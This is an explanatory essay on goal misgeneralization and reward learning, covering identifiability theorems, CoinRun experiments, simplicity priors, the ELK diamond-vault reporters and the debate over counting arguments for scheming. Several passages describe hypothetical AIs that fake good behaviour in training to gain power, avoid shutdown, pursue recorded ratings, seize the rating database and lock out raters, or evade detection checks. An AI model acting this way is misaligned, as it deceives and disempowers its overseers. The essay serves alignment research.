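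The word "may" here means only that developers can't rule the outcome out. Friedl and colleagues call a training method indifferent between two AIs if, for all the developers know, it could produce either, so their theorem gives no probability that training will go wrong. They state the result more strongly in their abstract, where they say that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest AI. But a method can use only such feedback without being indifferent, because neural networks learn some rules more readily than others. If developers knew that their network would always learn the honest rule, the theorem wouldn't apply to them.

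The model also assumes that the AI and the developers think about the world in terms of the same variables, so that a question means the same thing to both. This is reasonable for questions about whether a program works, but much less safe for questions about happiness, since an AI might have no concept that matches the human one. Friedl and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with their restriction to questions about the values of variables, and don't offer a solution to the problem they describe. Lemma 1 is broader in one respect than their theorem about predictable rater mistakes, because it doesn't assume that the AI's decision affects only its own reward, so it also covers AIs that act in the world.

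### Which rivals omniscience removes

Theorem 5.2 doesn't apply to an omniscient evaluator, because simulating its judgement is harmless, though the stored rating can still be a rival goal. But Lemma 1 applies to any two goals that training can't separate, and it doesn't mention evaluators. Suppose an omniscient engineer labels 10,000 solutions to programming exercises, and every correct solution happens to pass the tests supplied with its exercise while every faulty one fails them. "The code is correct" and "the code passes its tests" then both fit all 10,000 labels. An AI that learned to check for passed tests would approve a program that passes them and also deletes the user's files. The engineer would have rejected that program, but it wasn't in the training set.

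If training covered every possible condition, Lemma 1 would no longer apply either, because a rival goal with the same optimal behaviour as the intended one under all conditions can't be very bad under any of them. An omniscient evaluator therefore eliminates one important rival without extra data, but eliminating each of the others requires a case that distinguishes it from the intended goal, unless the learner already disfavours it.

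### What infinitely many correct comparisons would settle

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what would remain undetermined about the reward function even if developers collected infinitely many labels. For each kind of data, it groups together the reward functions that no amount of that data could distinguish.

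In this setting, a reward function assigns a number to each step an AI takes, based on the starting state, the action and the resulting state. The total reward for a sequence of steps is the sum of these numbers, with later steps counting for less. Suppose a rater compares stretches of behaviour and chooses between them with the probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula, so the choices are less consistent when two stretches have similar total rewards. If the rater compares every possible stretch, however short, those probabilities determine the reward for every step that can happen.

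If the rater compares only complete courses of events from the start, the comparisons leave more of the reward function undetermined. The reward for any step that the AI can never reach could be anything. A reward function can also give part of a reward early and subtract it later, which researchers call potential shaping. Suppose a robot gets 10 for entering a room, has to go through a corridor first, and values a reward one step later at 90% of its full amount. The route is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. A different reward function might give 4.5 for entering the corridor and 5 for entering the room, which comes to 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9. It also subtracts 5 for turning back, so entering the corridor and leaving again is worth 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0, as before. Every route has the same total under both functions, so no comparison of complete routes could reveal which one is the true one, and the difference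 doesn't matter.

An omniscient rater makes the problem worse because their unwavering choices reveal only the order of the outcomes. Suppose an AI must choose between a safe option worth 2 and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes, worth 1 and 10. The gamble is the better choice because it averages 5.5. If the safe option were worth 9 instead, it would be the better choice. The order of the three outcomes is the same in both cases, so even infinitely many correct comparisons of the outcomes would fit both reward functions, although the two functions lead to opposite choices.

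Developers can repair this by asking the rater to compare gambles as well as outcomes, for instance by choosing between the safe outcome and a coin flip between the other two. Skalse and colleagues show that correct answers to all such questions determine the reward except for its overall scale, potential shaping and its values on steps the AI can never reach.

Scale and shaping never change which behaviour is best. Unreachable steps don't change it either while the AI stays in the environment where it learned, but they become important when it moves to a new one. If an assistant could never transfer money during training, no comparison of things it could have done there constrains the reward for transferring money. An omniscient rater could judge such a transfer correctly, but the developers would have to think of including it. Skalse and colleagues note that if the two environments allow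 very different things to happen, what the system has learned about the new one depends mostly on its built-in tendencies.

The problem is worse for developers who learn a reward by watching an expert act. Suppose that pulling a lever opens door A or door B with equal probability, and that either result is worth 1. A reward function that assigns 11 to door A and −9 to door B also makes the lever worth 1 on average, so the expert would behave the same way under both. Now suppose that door A opens 60% of the time in the new environment. The lever's true value is still 1, but its value under the wrong reward function is 0.6 × 11 − 0.4 × 9 = 3. With larger numbers, that value could be anything. Skalse and colleagues prove the general result that wherever the probabilities have changed, data of this kind doesn't constrain the average reward of an action at all. Ratings have an advantage here because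 a rater who compares the two results directly will reveal that they are equally good.

All these results assume unlimited data and a finite environment. Real training sets leave much more open.

### A coin at the end of the level

The standard demonstration of the problem is an experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). It used the video game CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level and gets past enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns any. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them. The researchers trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin at the far right. Then they put the coin in random places.

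The agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Although the reward had been correct on every training level, "get the coin" and "go right" had always earned the same points.

An agent that runs to the right will pick up some coins by accident, so later researchers checked how much the coin attracted it. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a simple program that only ran and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The researchers attribute the difference to the agent's skill at dodging monsters and lava, and describe the agent jumping forever against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible in their own replication, and the agent's score hardly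 changed.

Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that predicted future reward. The critic's predictions were highest next to the wall at the end of the level, and they did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. When the researchers altered the wall so that the agent could pass through it, the actor kept going right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, away from the place the critic rated highest. The same correct rewards had therefore produced two different wrong goals in one agent. The critic has a similar job to a reward model, though it isn't one, and here it failed separately from the actor.

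The agents went for the coin far more reliably when it was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, or about 2,000 out of 100,000. Shah and colleagues found that placing the coin at random within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. This is relevant to Tyre's trillion examples because the improvement came from varying the coin's position, and another 100,000 levels with the coin at the end would presumably not have helped.

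Adding a little variety to the training data doesn't always stop a model from learning the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues also trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and the mouse learned to go to that corner. They then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner, and enlarged the region in stages. The mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer always worked.

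Armstrong and colleagues, whose company sells alignment methods, tried to resolve the ambiguity with a single question. Their algorithm used 50 of the new levels, without receiving any reward, to construct two candidate reward functions, which amounted to "get the coin" and "go right". A person then saw one image for each function and chose the correct one. After further training on the chosen function, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. This is a clear improvement for one bit of information, though well short of the "solving" in the paper's subtitle. The person needed no special knowledge, and the improvement came from the algorithm identifying which two goals to distinguish.

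### Correct rewards and wrong goals elsewhere

In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. The training rewards were correct, but they fit both the goal of reaching yellow objects and the goal of reaching diagonal lines. It is hard to say which goal was right, and the people who designed the reward may not have decided either. If they hadn't, even an omniscient rater couldn't have reported which one they intended.

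Lemma 1 requires an exact tie between two goals, but learners can also go wrong when the correct labels favour the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues built a game in which an agent uses keys to open chests and gets a reward for each chest it opens, but none for collecting keys. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

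Shah and colleagues found something similar in a game where an agent collects apples and avoids monsters, and can pick up shields to destroy them. They trained one agent on games of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always around, so shields were useful. In games of 200 steps, this agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept favouring shields over apples. Agents trained on games of 100 steps, which included quiet periods, didn't do this. The 25-step games did contain evidence that apples were the goal, since the agent was rewarded for eating them. But an agent that overvalued shields did well enough in those games that training didn't correct the mistake.

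Shah and colleagues tested an agent that researchers in an earlier project had trained to visit coloured spheres in the right order. The agent had often trained alongside an expert bot that knew the order, and it learned to follow the bot. When Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with a bot that always went in a wrong order, the agent followed that one too. The agent lost points at each wrong sphere and did far worse than one moving at random. It could observe its own rewards, so it had the information it needed to see that something was wrong.

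Shah and colleagues also consider the more extreme possibility that an AI with a goal its developers don't want might behave perfectly throughout training because it knows they would shut it down if it behaved badly. Correct ratings of its behaviour can't distinguish it from an AI with the intended goal. An omniscient rater would know what it was planning, but this would only help if the rating covered the AI's reasons as well as its actions.

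Most of these experiments concern systems that act, but the same thing happens in systems that only classify, which are closer to reward models. In a study that Shah and colleagues cite, researchers trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies and deliberately chose wolf pictures that all had snow in them. Although every label was correct, the classifier learned to detect snow.

The evidence from language models is thinner. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten example dialogues. In each, a computer evaluated an expression such as x + y − 3 after asking the user for the values of two unknowns. Gopher then correctly handled expressions with one or three unknowns. When there were none, it still asked a question first, such as "What's 6?", although the prompt included an instruction to give the value once all the variables were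 known. All ten examples were correct, and they fitted both "ask for what you don't know" and "ask something before answering". Gopher dates from 2021, and the examples were in its prompt, so this is a small case of misgeneralisation and involves no reward.

Their other language-model case is InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained with human feedback to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, it gave detailed advice. Shah and colleagues suggest that its training may have consisted mostly of innocent questions, for which "be informative" and "be informative unless it does harm" lead to the same answers. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first, so they might have approved of the advice. One of the InstructGPT researchers guessed that the ratings on such questions were inconsistent. A clean demonstration requires labels that everyone agrees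 are correct, and these are much easier to get for coins than for advice.

Shah and colleagues point out that they designed many of their examples to produce failures, so the examples give little idea of how common such failures are. Later work has been more systematic. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares several training methods on levels where the intended goal and a rival goal call for different behaviour. When agents did badly on the intended goal, they did well on the rival, although the researchers had never used the rival as a reward. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers more than 100 ways of training an agent, each tested in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. It aims to predict from an agent's training which of the goals consistent with that training the agent will pursue.

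## How a simplicity prior chooses between goals that fit equally well

In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Wentworth noted that a simplicity prior could decide between "happy humans" and "ratings indicating happy humans" when both goals fit the labels equally well. A simplicity prior is a learner's tendency to prefer the rule with the shorter description when several rules fit equally well. It is fairly easy to work out how strong this tendency could be in theory, but much harder to say which of the two goals it would favour.

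### Description length and the 40-bit example

The description length of a rule, also called its Kolmogorov complexity and written K, is the number of bits in the shortest computer program that carries out the rule. A rule that labels every picnic "happy" takes a very short program. A rule that labels 10,000 picnics according to a random list of "happy" and "unhappy" takes about 10,000 bits, because the program has to contain the list. No general method can compute K, so any figure for the K of a human value is made up, including the one below.

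In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior, the probability given to a rule before any data comes in, that halves with every extra bit in the rule's description, so a rule of length K gets a weight of 2^(−K). *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* explains this prior as the probability that a universal computer will produce a given output if fair coin flips supply its program. The flips have a 1 in 1,024 chance of spelling out a particular 10-bit program and a 1 in 2,048 chance for an 11-bit one.

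Labels then change the odds between two goals by Bayes' rule:

odds after the labels = odds before × (probability of the labels under goal 1 ÷ probability of the labels under goal 2)

If both goals fit all the labels equally well, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the odds in favour of the simpler goal stay at their prior value of 2 to the power of the difference in K. Because only the difference matters, the odds favour a 1,000-bit goal over a 1,040-bit one by the same factor, 2^40, as they favour a 100-bit goal over a 140-bit one.

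Suppose the intended values take 40 more bits to specify than a rival goal, about as much information as five characters of plain text. The prior odds against the intended values are then 2^40 to 1, or about 1.1 trillion to one. Tyre's trillion happy picnics don't change these odds if they count as happy under both goals, because each label multiplies the odds by 1.

If each goal gives a probability of 0.99 to the label it predicts, as in the 663-bit calculation, however, one correctly labelled distinguishing case multiplies the odds in favour of the intended values by 99, or about 6.6 bits.

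| Correctly labelled distinguishing cases | Evidence for the intended values | Resulting odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits | 1.1 trillion to 1 against |
| 1 | 6.6 bits | 11 billion to 1 against |
| 6 | 39.8 bits | 1.2 to 1 against |
| 7 | 46.4 bits | 85 to 1 in favour |

Seven well-chosen labels can therefore overcome this rival's lead, even when a trillion others can't. But another short goal that agrees with the intended values on those seven cases keeps its whole lead. The method also works better against a rival like "the code passes its tests" than against "the recorded rating is high", because any label the developers enter becomes a recorded rating and so fits the second goal too.

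### A limit on mistakes that is no limit on harm

Solomonoff proved a theorem in 1978 that makes the simplicity prior look much safer than the trillion-to-one odds suggest. Imagine a predictor that uses this prior and states, before each label arrives, its probability that the label will be "good". Take the difference between that and the true probability, square it, and add up the squares over an endless sequence of labels. As Hutter (2000), in *Error Bounds for Universal Solomonoff Sequence Prediction*, gives the result for two possible labels, the expected total is at most

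(ln 2 / 2) × K

up to an additive constant, where K is the description length of the process that generates the labels. Since ln 2 / 2 is about 0.35, a process of 1,000 bits allows a total of about 347, however many labels follow. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), the predictions therefore converge rapidly to the true probabilities, whatever the process is, as long as a computer could run it.

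The reason is easiest to see when the labels follow a fixed rule. The true rule starts with at least 2^(−K) of the total weight. Whenever the predictor gives the true label a probability below one half, rules that predict a wrong label hold more than half of the weight. They lose it when the label arrives, so the true rule's share more than doubles. That share can double at most K times before it reaches 1, so the predictor can make at most K such mistakes. In the 40-bit example, the extra length of the intended values adds at most 40 to that limit.

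The limit of forty mistakes in an endless sequence counts every mistake equally, however much harm it does. Mislabelling a picnic is one mistake, and so is seizing the rating database and locking the raters out. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* covers losses as well as errors, but it caps the harm from any single mistake by assuming that the loss at each step is between 0 and 1. If one mistake could do a million times more harm, the limit on total harm would be a million times higher.

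When two goals agree on every training label, any mistakes that could distinguish them come after training. The proof also requires the predictor to see the true label after each prediction. A deployed policy may get no more labels, especially if its first serious mistake is to remove the people who supply them, and it can then repeat the same mistake indefinitely.

Using the theorem to defend training on ratings has another problem. The rating process, including the database, generates the labels, so if the recorded ratings and human happiness ever diverge, the theorem guarantees that predictions converge to the recorded ratings.

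### Which goal has the shorter description

The goal "happy humans" seems shorter to describe than "high ratings", so a simplicity prior should favour it. A rating depends on whether the humans are happy, but also on what the rater sees and decides, which button the rater presses and how the software stores the press. As in Arbital's strawberry example, a concept late in the causal chain takes account of everything before it, so a full description of the rating process would have to include a description of happiness. This is especially clear with an omniscient rater, because nobody can specify which judgements are correct without specifying what happiness is.

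But a goal doesn't have to describe how its target works. Someone can want whatever is in a sealed envelope without being able to describe the contents. Similarly, an AI with a detailed model of the world could have the goal that a certain database field should contain a high number, and use the model to work out what affects that field. Programmers call this kind of reference a pointer. The goal's description could be very short, because it would include the field's location and nothing about happiness.

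The same trick works for happiness if the AI's model of the world already contains the concept. The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that some concepts are so useful for modelling the world that almost any capable learner will arrive at them. Wentworth thinks this is broadly right but is unsure how natural a concept happiness is. He says a concept can be fuzzy in two ways. It may be a single cluster of cases with a blurred edge but a definite centre, or it may be several separate clusters that share a name. In his example of the second kind, Alice wants a "flurgle", which might mean a chair, a petunia, a volcano or a whale. Bob can't satisfy her by handing over a petunia just because it is one of the candidates.

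Tyre guessed that happiness was somewhere in between, a group of tight clusters fairly close together. If so, a description of the intended values has to point to several concepts and give each a weight. With four concepts and ten bits per weight, the weights alone would take 40 bits. A recorded rating is just one number. This seems to be the best reason to expect "ratings indicating happy humans" to have a shorter description, and it depends on happiness being messy rather than on ratings being especially simple.

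In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AIs might fake good behaviour in training, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions whether pointing to a complicated concept takes more bits than pointing to a simple one. *Wabi-sabi*, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty, may be harder to learn than "pleasure", but it isn't clear that someone who has learned both concepts needs anything more to pursue wabi-sabi than to pursue pleasure.

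In one of Carlsmith's toy models, an AI keeps its concepts in a numbered database, with the goal the developers specified at position 12,634 and reward at position 35,364. These positions take 14 and 16 bits to write, so the specified goal is 2 bits shorter and four times as probable. Any goal in the first hundred positions takes at most 7 bits, so if it also led to good behaviour in training, it would be at least 128 times as probable as the specified goal. The positions are invented, but they illustrate how a third goal, unrelated to happiness or ratings, could be more probable than either.

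He also estimates that such differences in simplicity are probably very small. An AI with 2^50 concepts, about a quadrillion, could give each a different 50-bit label, so an efficient pointer to a concept takes no more than 50 bits on average. If each bit takes one parameter, 50 bits would use one twenty-billionth of a model with a trillion parameters.

Under the 2^(−K) prior, though, 50 bits means odds of about a quadrillion to one. The two figures don't conflict, because these odds apply only if training really weights goals by 2^(−K), in which case a few dozen bits would be decisive. The reason Carlsmith finds most convincing for expecting simplicity to matter is that a simpler algorithm leaves more of the network's parameters free for other uses, which may raise its reward. That reason is weaker, since saving 40 parameters out of a trillion would raise the reward by next to nothing.

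K also depends on the language in which the program is written. The lengths given by any two universal programming languages differ by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between them. Enough data will outweigh this constant, so people often ignore it. Carlsmith isn't sure when that is safe, and it plainly isn't here, because goals that agree on every label fit all the data equally well. In a language with a single word for human happiness and no words for software, "happy humans" would be far shorter than a goal about software. In a language designed for managing databases, it would be longer. For an AI, the relevant language is presumably its own stock of concepts, most of which it acquires before anyone rates its behaviour.

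### Two reporters in the diamond vault

Christiano and colleagues made a closely related comparison using their imaginary AI that guards a diamond. The AI has a predictor, which works out what the vault's camera will show if the AI carries out a plan. It also has a reporter, which answers people's questions about what is happening and has access to the predictor's internal workings. The developers train the reporter on questions that people can answer reliably.

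Training on error-free labels might produce either of two reporters. The direct translator finds the relevant facts in the predictor's model and puts them into human terms. For example, if the predictor keeps track of what occupies each point in space, the translator would look up the diamond's coordinates and answer "in the vault" or "in a robber's bag". The human simulator, a kind of evaluation simulator, answers with whatever a person would believe after watching the video.

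The report proposes several ways to favour the translator, the first of which is to penalise complexity. The simulator has to contain a model of a whole person, including all their concepts and how they connect, while the translator only has to locate each concept in the predictor's model. For a single narrow question, such as where the diamond is, the translator needs very few concepts.

This advantage may not last as the predictor grows, because the model of the person stays the same size while the translation can get longer. Working out how many people are in a room is easy if the predictor represents the world as solid objects, harder if it uses molecules, and harder still if it uses atoms or fields. At some point the translation could take more bits than the model of the person. Christiano and colleagues concede that this example is unrealistic and that the progression must end, because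 physics has limited complexity, but they think other mismatches between human and machine concepts could have the same effect.

Christiano and colleagues also consider a penalty on computation. The simulator has to infer a person's beliefs from the video for every question, whereas the translator can reuse reasoning that the predictor has already done. But if the training questions are easy for a person, simulating that person's reasoning also takes little computation, and looking things up in a predictor with 10^13 variables may take a lot. Harder questions would help only if the translator could answer them with less computation than the simulator. Neither could read an encrypted message, for instance. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample less conclusive than the first, and leave open that a clever choice of training questions could give the translator a lasting advantage.

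A third penalty would apply to reporters that rely on results the predictor computes late. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that a robber takes the diamond. The simulator must usually wait until the predictor has also computed whether anyone will notice, for example because a fake picture in front of the camera later tears. But a careful robber might tamper with the camera first and decide afterwards whether to steal anything. The predictor would then compute what people will believe before it computes what will happen to the diamond, and a reporter that answers at the earliest opportunity would say that the diamond is safe.

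After publishing the report, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better ideas. Some entries proposed detecting a human simulator by checking whether it would also help with other tasks that involve predicting people. The Center's *ELK prize results* describes a simulator that would evade this check because it is scrambled so that it still gives the same answers but is no use for the other tasks.

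These counterexamples are all worst cases. The researchers treat a proposal as defeated once they can describe any possible AI for which it would fail, so the counterexamples show that the proposals aren't guaranteed to work, but not that the simulator is the more likely outcome. The theorem by Friedl and colleagues about error-free labels also doesn't apply to these proposals, because they penalise one reporter more than another instead of treating them equally.

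### If the person in the vault knew everything

The counterexample to the complexity penalty works because a person's understanding has a fixed size and the predictor's model can outgrow it. An omniscient person's understanding has no such limit. To simulate someone who would spot every trick, including ones based on transistor physics that no scientist has worked out, a reporter would need the truth about every plan. Its best source is the predictor's model, and the direct translator reads its answers from there. Two rules that give the same answers in every case have the same K, however differently people describe them. A perfect simulator of an omniscient person could differ from the direct translator only where the predictor's model lacked the answer.

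However, training could still produce a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer. If an ordinary viewer would understand every training video, the omniscient person's labels are identical to those an ordinary viewer would have given, so this reporter fits them perfectly even though no ordinary viewer labelled anything. Only videos that would fool an ordinary viewer can rule it out.

Christiano and colleagues tried to get labels like that from ordinary people by having one person operate the vault and try to trick another. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera. The operator exploits number 9, while the viewer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. The operator supplies the correct label, so a reporter that simulates this viewer loses points. But a reporter that simulates a more thorough viewer, who checks all hundred, fits the labels again.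 The researchers then imagined AI assistants that taught the operator new science, but the simulated viewer could improve in the same way. For any viewer who knows less than everything, there are videos that an omniscient rater would label correctly and the viewer wouldn't. A reporter that simulates that viewer would therefore lose points, as long as the training set includes some of those videos.

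A pointer to the database, such as "the number in this field", is equally short whether an ordinary or an omniscient rater enters the number. So if the pointer argument is right about ordinary raters, it is right about omniscient ones too. A penalty on computation would instead favour "happy humans", because that goal only requires a system to work out whether the humans are happy. To predict what an omniscient rater will enter, the system also has to work out whether anything will interfere with the entry. This extra step probably adds little computation in training, though, where nothing usually interferes.

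### How far neural networks favour simple functions

No computer can run Solomonoff's method exactly, and developers don't try to. They train neural networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the network's parameters in many small steps that each reduce its errors on some of the data. Whether SGD favours simple solutions as a simplicity prior does is an empirical question.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope describe an experiment in which researchers trained a network on 992 four-digit addition problems. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums. The number of functions that get all 992 right, whatever they answer on the rest, has more than 430 million digits, and nearly all of those functions are useless on new problems. The network nevertheless learned to solve addition problems it hadn't seen.

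Networks can learn the useless functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for doing badly on examples outside the training set, and got ones that were almost perfect in training and no better than chance elsewhere. The parameters of these networks were often close to those of networks that generalised well. Ordinary training still produced a network that generalised well, with 98.5% accuracy on new examples.

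The kind of simplicity involved is less clear. Carlsmith reports experiments by Mingard and colleagues, who found that networks with random parameters, before any training, already compute simple functions more often than complicated ones. They measured simplicity by how far a standard method could compress the function's outputs. The Levin bound, a theorem that limits a function's probability to about 2^(−K), where K is its Kolmogorov complexity, might explain this result, but Carlsmith suspects that it explains very little, because any distribution allows short codes for whatever it makes common. Belrose agrees that networks are biased towards functions that are "simple" in some sense, but would be shocked if that sense had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity. Belrose and Pope describe a different bias, towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little.

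The trillion-to-one figure therefore can't be applied to a real network. The general tendency towards simpler goals fits the CoinRun experiments, since "go right" is plausibly simpler than "find the coin and go to it". A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay observes that moving the coin in a few training levels needn't have made the agent pursue the coin, since astronomically many strange goals would also have fitted the altered levels. Those goals would presumably have been more complicated than going for the coin.

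Carlsmith gives a reason for caution about extending such results from arithmetic and image recognition to the goals a policy will end up pursuing. A bias towards simplicity may help networks because patterns in the world tend to be simple, so simple guesses are more often right. Unless there are moral facts for an AI to discover, this reasoning doesn't apply to goals, because there is no true goal for a simple guess to match.

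### The dispute over counting goals

Similar reasoning appears in the counting argument that Carlsmith sets out for expecting schemers, meaning AIs that behave well in training so that they can gain power later. Almost any long-term goal could motivate scheming, whereas an AI that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, so there are more possible schemers than non-schemers. The simplicity version adds that training can select from this wide range of goals and so find one that is very short to specify. Carlsmith thinks schemers probably have a small advantage in simplicity. He also points out that relying on simplicity alone has the odd implication that an AI trained only to collect gold coins should end up wanting hydrogen, if "maximise hydrogen" happened to be the shortest long-term goal.

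Belrose and Pope reply that the counting argument would also prove that neural networks can't generalise. There are vastly more ways to fit the 992 sums and fail elsewhere than to learn addition, but networks learn addition anyway. They think the argument fails because it relies on the principle of indifference, which gives each possibility the same probability unless there is reason to favour one. They make the same objection to the simplicity version, since a network could fit the training set and then do something very simple elsewhere, such as always giving the same answer. They put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

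The objection to the simplicity version is the weaker of the two. A program that adds correctly on the 992 training problems and answers zero to all others must contain some way of recognising those 992 problems. This makes it much longer than a program that just adds, so a simplicity prior correctly favours addition.

In the comments on the essay, Steven Byrnes also defends counting, arguing that it is equivalent to simplicity if done properly. "The goal is" is a shorter string than "The goal is helpfulness", and if random bits fill the space after it, the result is a random goal. In the addition example, a program that answers every problem with whatever random bits come next is very short and can produce every possible function. But to survive training, its bits must match all 992 correct sums by luck, a chance of 1 in 19,999^992, which is equivalent to about 14,000 extra bits of description.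 A program that adds needs far fewer bits, so counting in this way also predicts that networks will generalise.

According to Byrnes, a scheming AI will give the right answers in training whatever its goal is, if it understands that doing so will serve its later plans. Correct labels therefore heavily penalise random behaviour, but not a random goal whose owner behaves well for strategic reasons. This argument assumes an AI capable of such strategy. Byrnes says the CoinRun agents were nowhere near that, and has doubts about describing current language models this way. He also accepts that a prior that penalises computation would count against deception, because a deceiver has to keep track of both the truth and its story.

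A later essay, *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), returns to the problem of what "random" means. It uses the mathematician Joseph Bertrand's puzzle about the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the sides of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The probability is 1/3 if one draws the chord between two random points on the circle, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. The proportion of friendly goals among "random" goals also depends on how one picks them.

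One commenter argued that friendly goals would be extremely rare under almost any way of sampling goals, unless someone built very specific information into the method. The essay's author replied with an example from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, yet natural selection has made legs common among such animals. Unlike Belrose and Pope, the author accepts counting as some evidence, but gives it less weight the further it is from how developers train these systems. The author thinks nobody really knows how hard it would be to build a training process that is as reliable at producing AIs that don't kill people as evolution is at producing legs.

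## How pretraining, chance and training history affect the choice

Gradient descent starts from one particular network and changes it a little at a time, so the effect of each label depends on what the network has already learned. When several goals fit all the labels, the one a network learns may therefore depend on where training started and what happened during it, as well as on which goal is simplest. An ideal Bayesian learner, by contrast, would weigh every possible goal at once and reach the same odds whatever order the labels arrived in.

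### Which goal comes first

In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Tyre suggested that an AI might come to care about people before it was able to care about ratings. Early in training, an AI has no detailed model of how people produce ratings. It learns that particular things are good or bad, and generalises from them with partial success. "Don't hurt the humans" is an easier idea to arrive at than "do whatever the rating process will score highly", so Tyre expected it to have more influence at this stage. Some of that influence might survive after the AI worked out where its ratings came from.

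Tyre noticed that this hope requires the AI to generalise by just the right amount. If it generalises too little, it might learn that stabbing people with pine-handled knives is wrong without learning the same about birch-handled ones. If it generalises more, it learns that violating people's bodily autonomy is bad, which is what Tyre wants. But if it generalises even more, it will learn that a single rating process explains all its examples, and it will follow the ratings wherever they conflict with the obvious meaning of an example.

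Wentworth replied that "don't hurt the humans" could be in the AI either as an urge that directly triggers or blocks certain behaviour, or as a concept that the AI uses as a target when it searches for plans. Roughly, he thinks an AI is generally intelligent only to the extent that it works in the second way. Humans are a jumble of both, but he thinks they are a poor guide because they are about the least intelligent creatures that could have taken over the world. Developers would probably keep training an AI for a while after it passed that level, so he expects AIs to have fewer leftover urges than people. But he said an AI might be as much of a jumble as humans are if it becomes powerful mainly after training, for instance because users discover better ways to prompt it.

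Tyre was only partly convinced, and guessed that GPT-4 was closer to a set of overlapping heuristics than to a planner with a target. But Tyre also saw that heuristics wouldn't give much protection, because an AI with a long list of forbidden acts can still choose the most harmful act that isn't on the list.

They were discussing raters who make mistakes, and omniscient raters would change the argument in Tyre's favour. Tyre worried that every rating would be at least weak evidence for "follow the rating process", so enough ratings would eventually replace any simpler motivation. Error-free labels that fit both goals wouldn't do this, so if an AI learned early on to care about people, training on such labels would create no pressure to replace that motivation. The same is true of a bad goal that the AI happens to learn first, such as "go right" in CoinRun.

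*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which networks trained by gradient descent learned simpler functions before more complicated ones. This is some evidence that simpler goals come first, which supports Tyre if concern for people is the simpler goal. But Tyre describes an AI that learns about people and ratings during the same training. A language model has usually been trained on a great deal of text about both, including descriptions of RLHF, before anyone rates its answers.

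### What a model knows before its first rating

Optimists about alignment expect learned values to generalise well mainly because of this early knowledge. People write constantly about what is good and bad, so a model that learns to predict their text will also pick up human values. Adding a single layer turns such a model into a reward model, and this works well enough to suggest that the pretrained network already contains most of what a reward model needs.

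The optimists add that judging is generally easier than doing. Checking a proof takes less work than finding one, and small children can tell when things aren't going their way long before they can do much about it. They also think most human problems come from people not knowing what they want or being unable to get it, and few from mistaking a bad situation for a good one. A judge can also be cautious, because treating every doubtful case as bad usually does little harm, whereas an agent that never tries anything uncertain won't achieve much. On this view, an AI's grasp of values should generalise further than its ability to act on them, so it would keep up as the AI became more capable.

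Wentworth accepts that an AI would form a roughly human concept of happiness, even without labelled examples, but not that training on ratings would make it pursue that concept. The AI would also have read about databases, so it could learn to pursue the ratings recorded in one instead. The optimistic argument therefore gives more reason to expect good reward models than good policies. Its proponents concede that they don't fully understand how to get values into the parts of a system that learn by trial and error.

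They also concede that a policy might find inputs that the reward model scores wrongly. Caution would protect against this only if the reward model could flag unfamiliar inputs as uncertain, and the experiments on chance described below suggest that it often can't.

Pretraining may also give different models different values. Christian and colleagues tested ten leading reward models built on two families of open language models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the reward for every word or word fragment in each model's vocabulary. Reward models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", while those built on Gemma gave them to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". In an earlier comparison of two reward models that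 one developer had trained on the same preference data, the highest-scoring answers were variations of "Love" for the Gemma model and "Freedom" for the Llama model.

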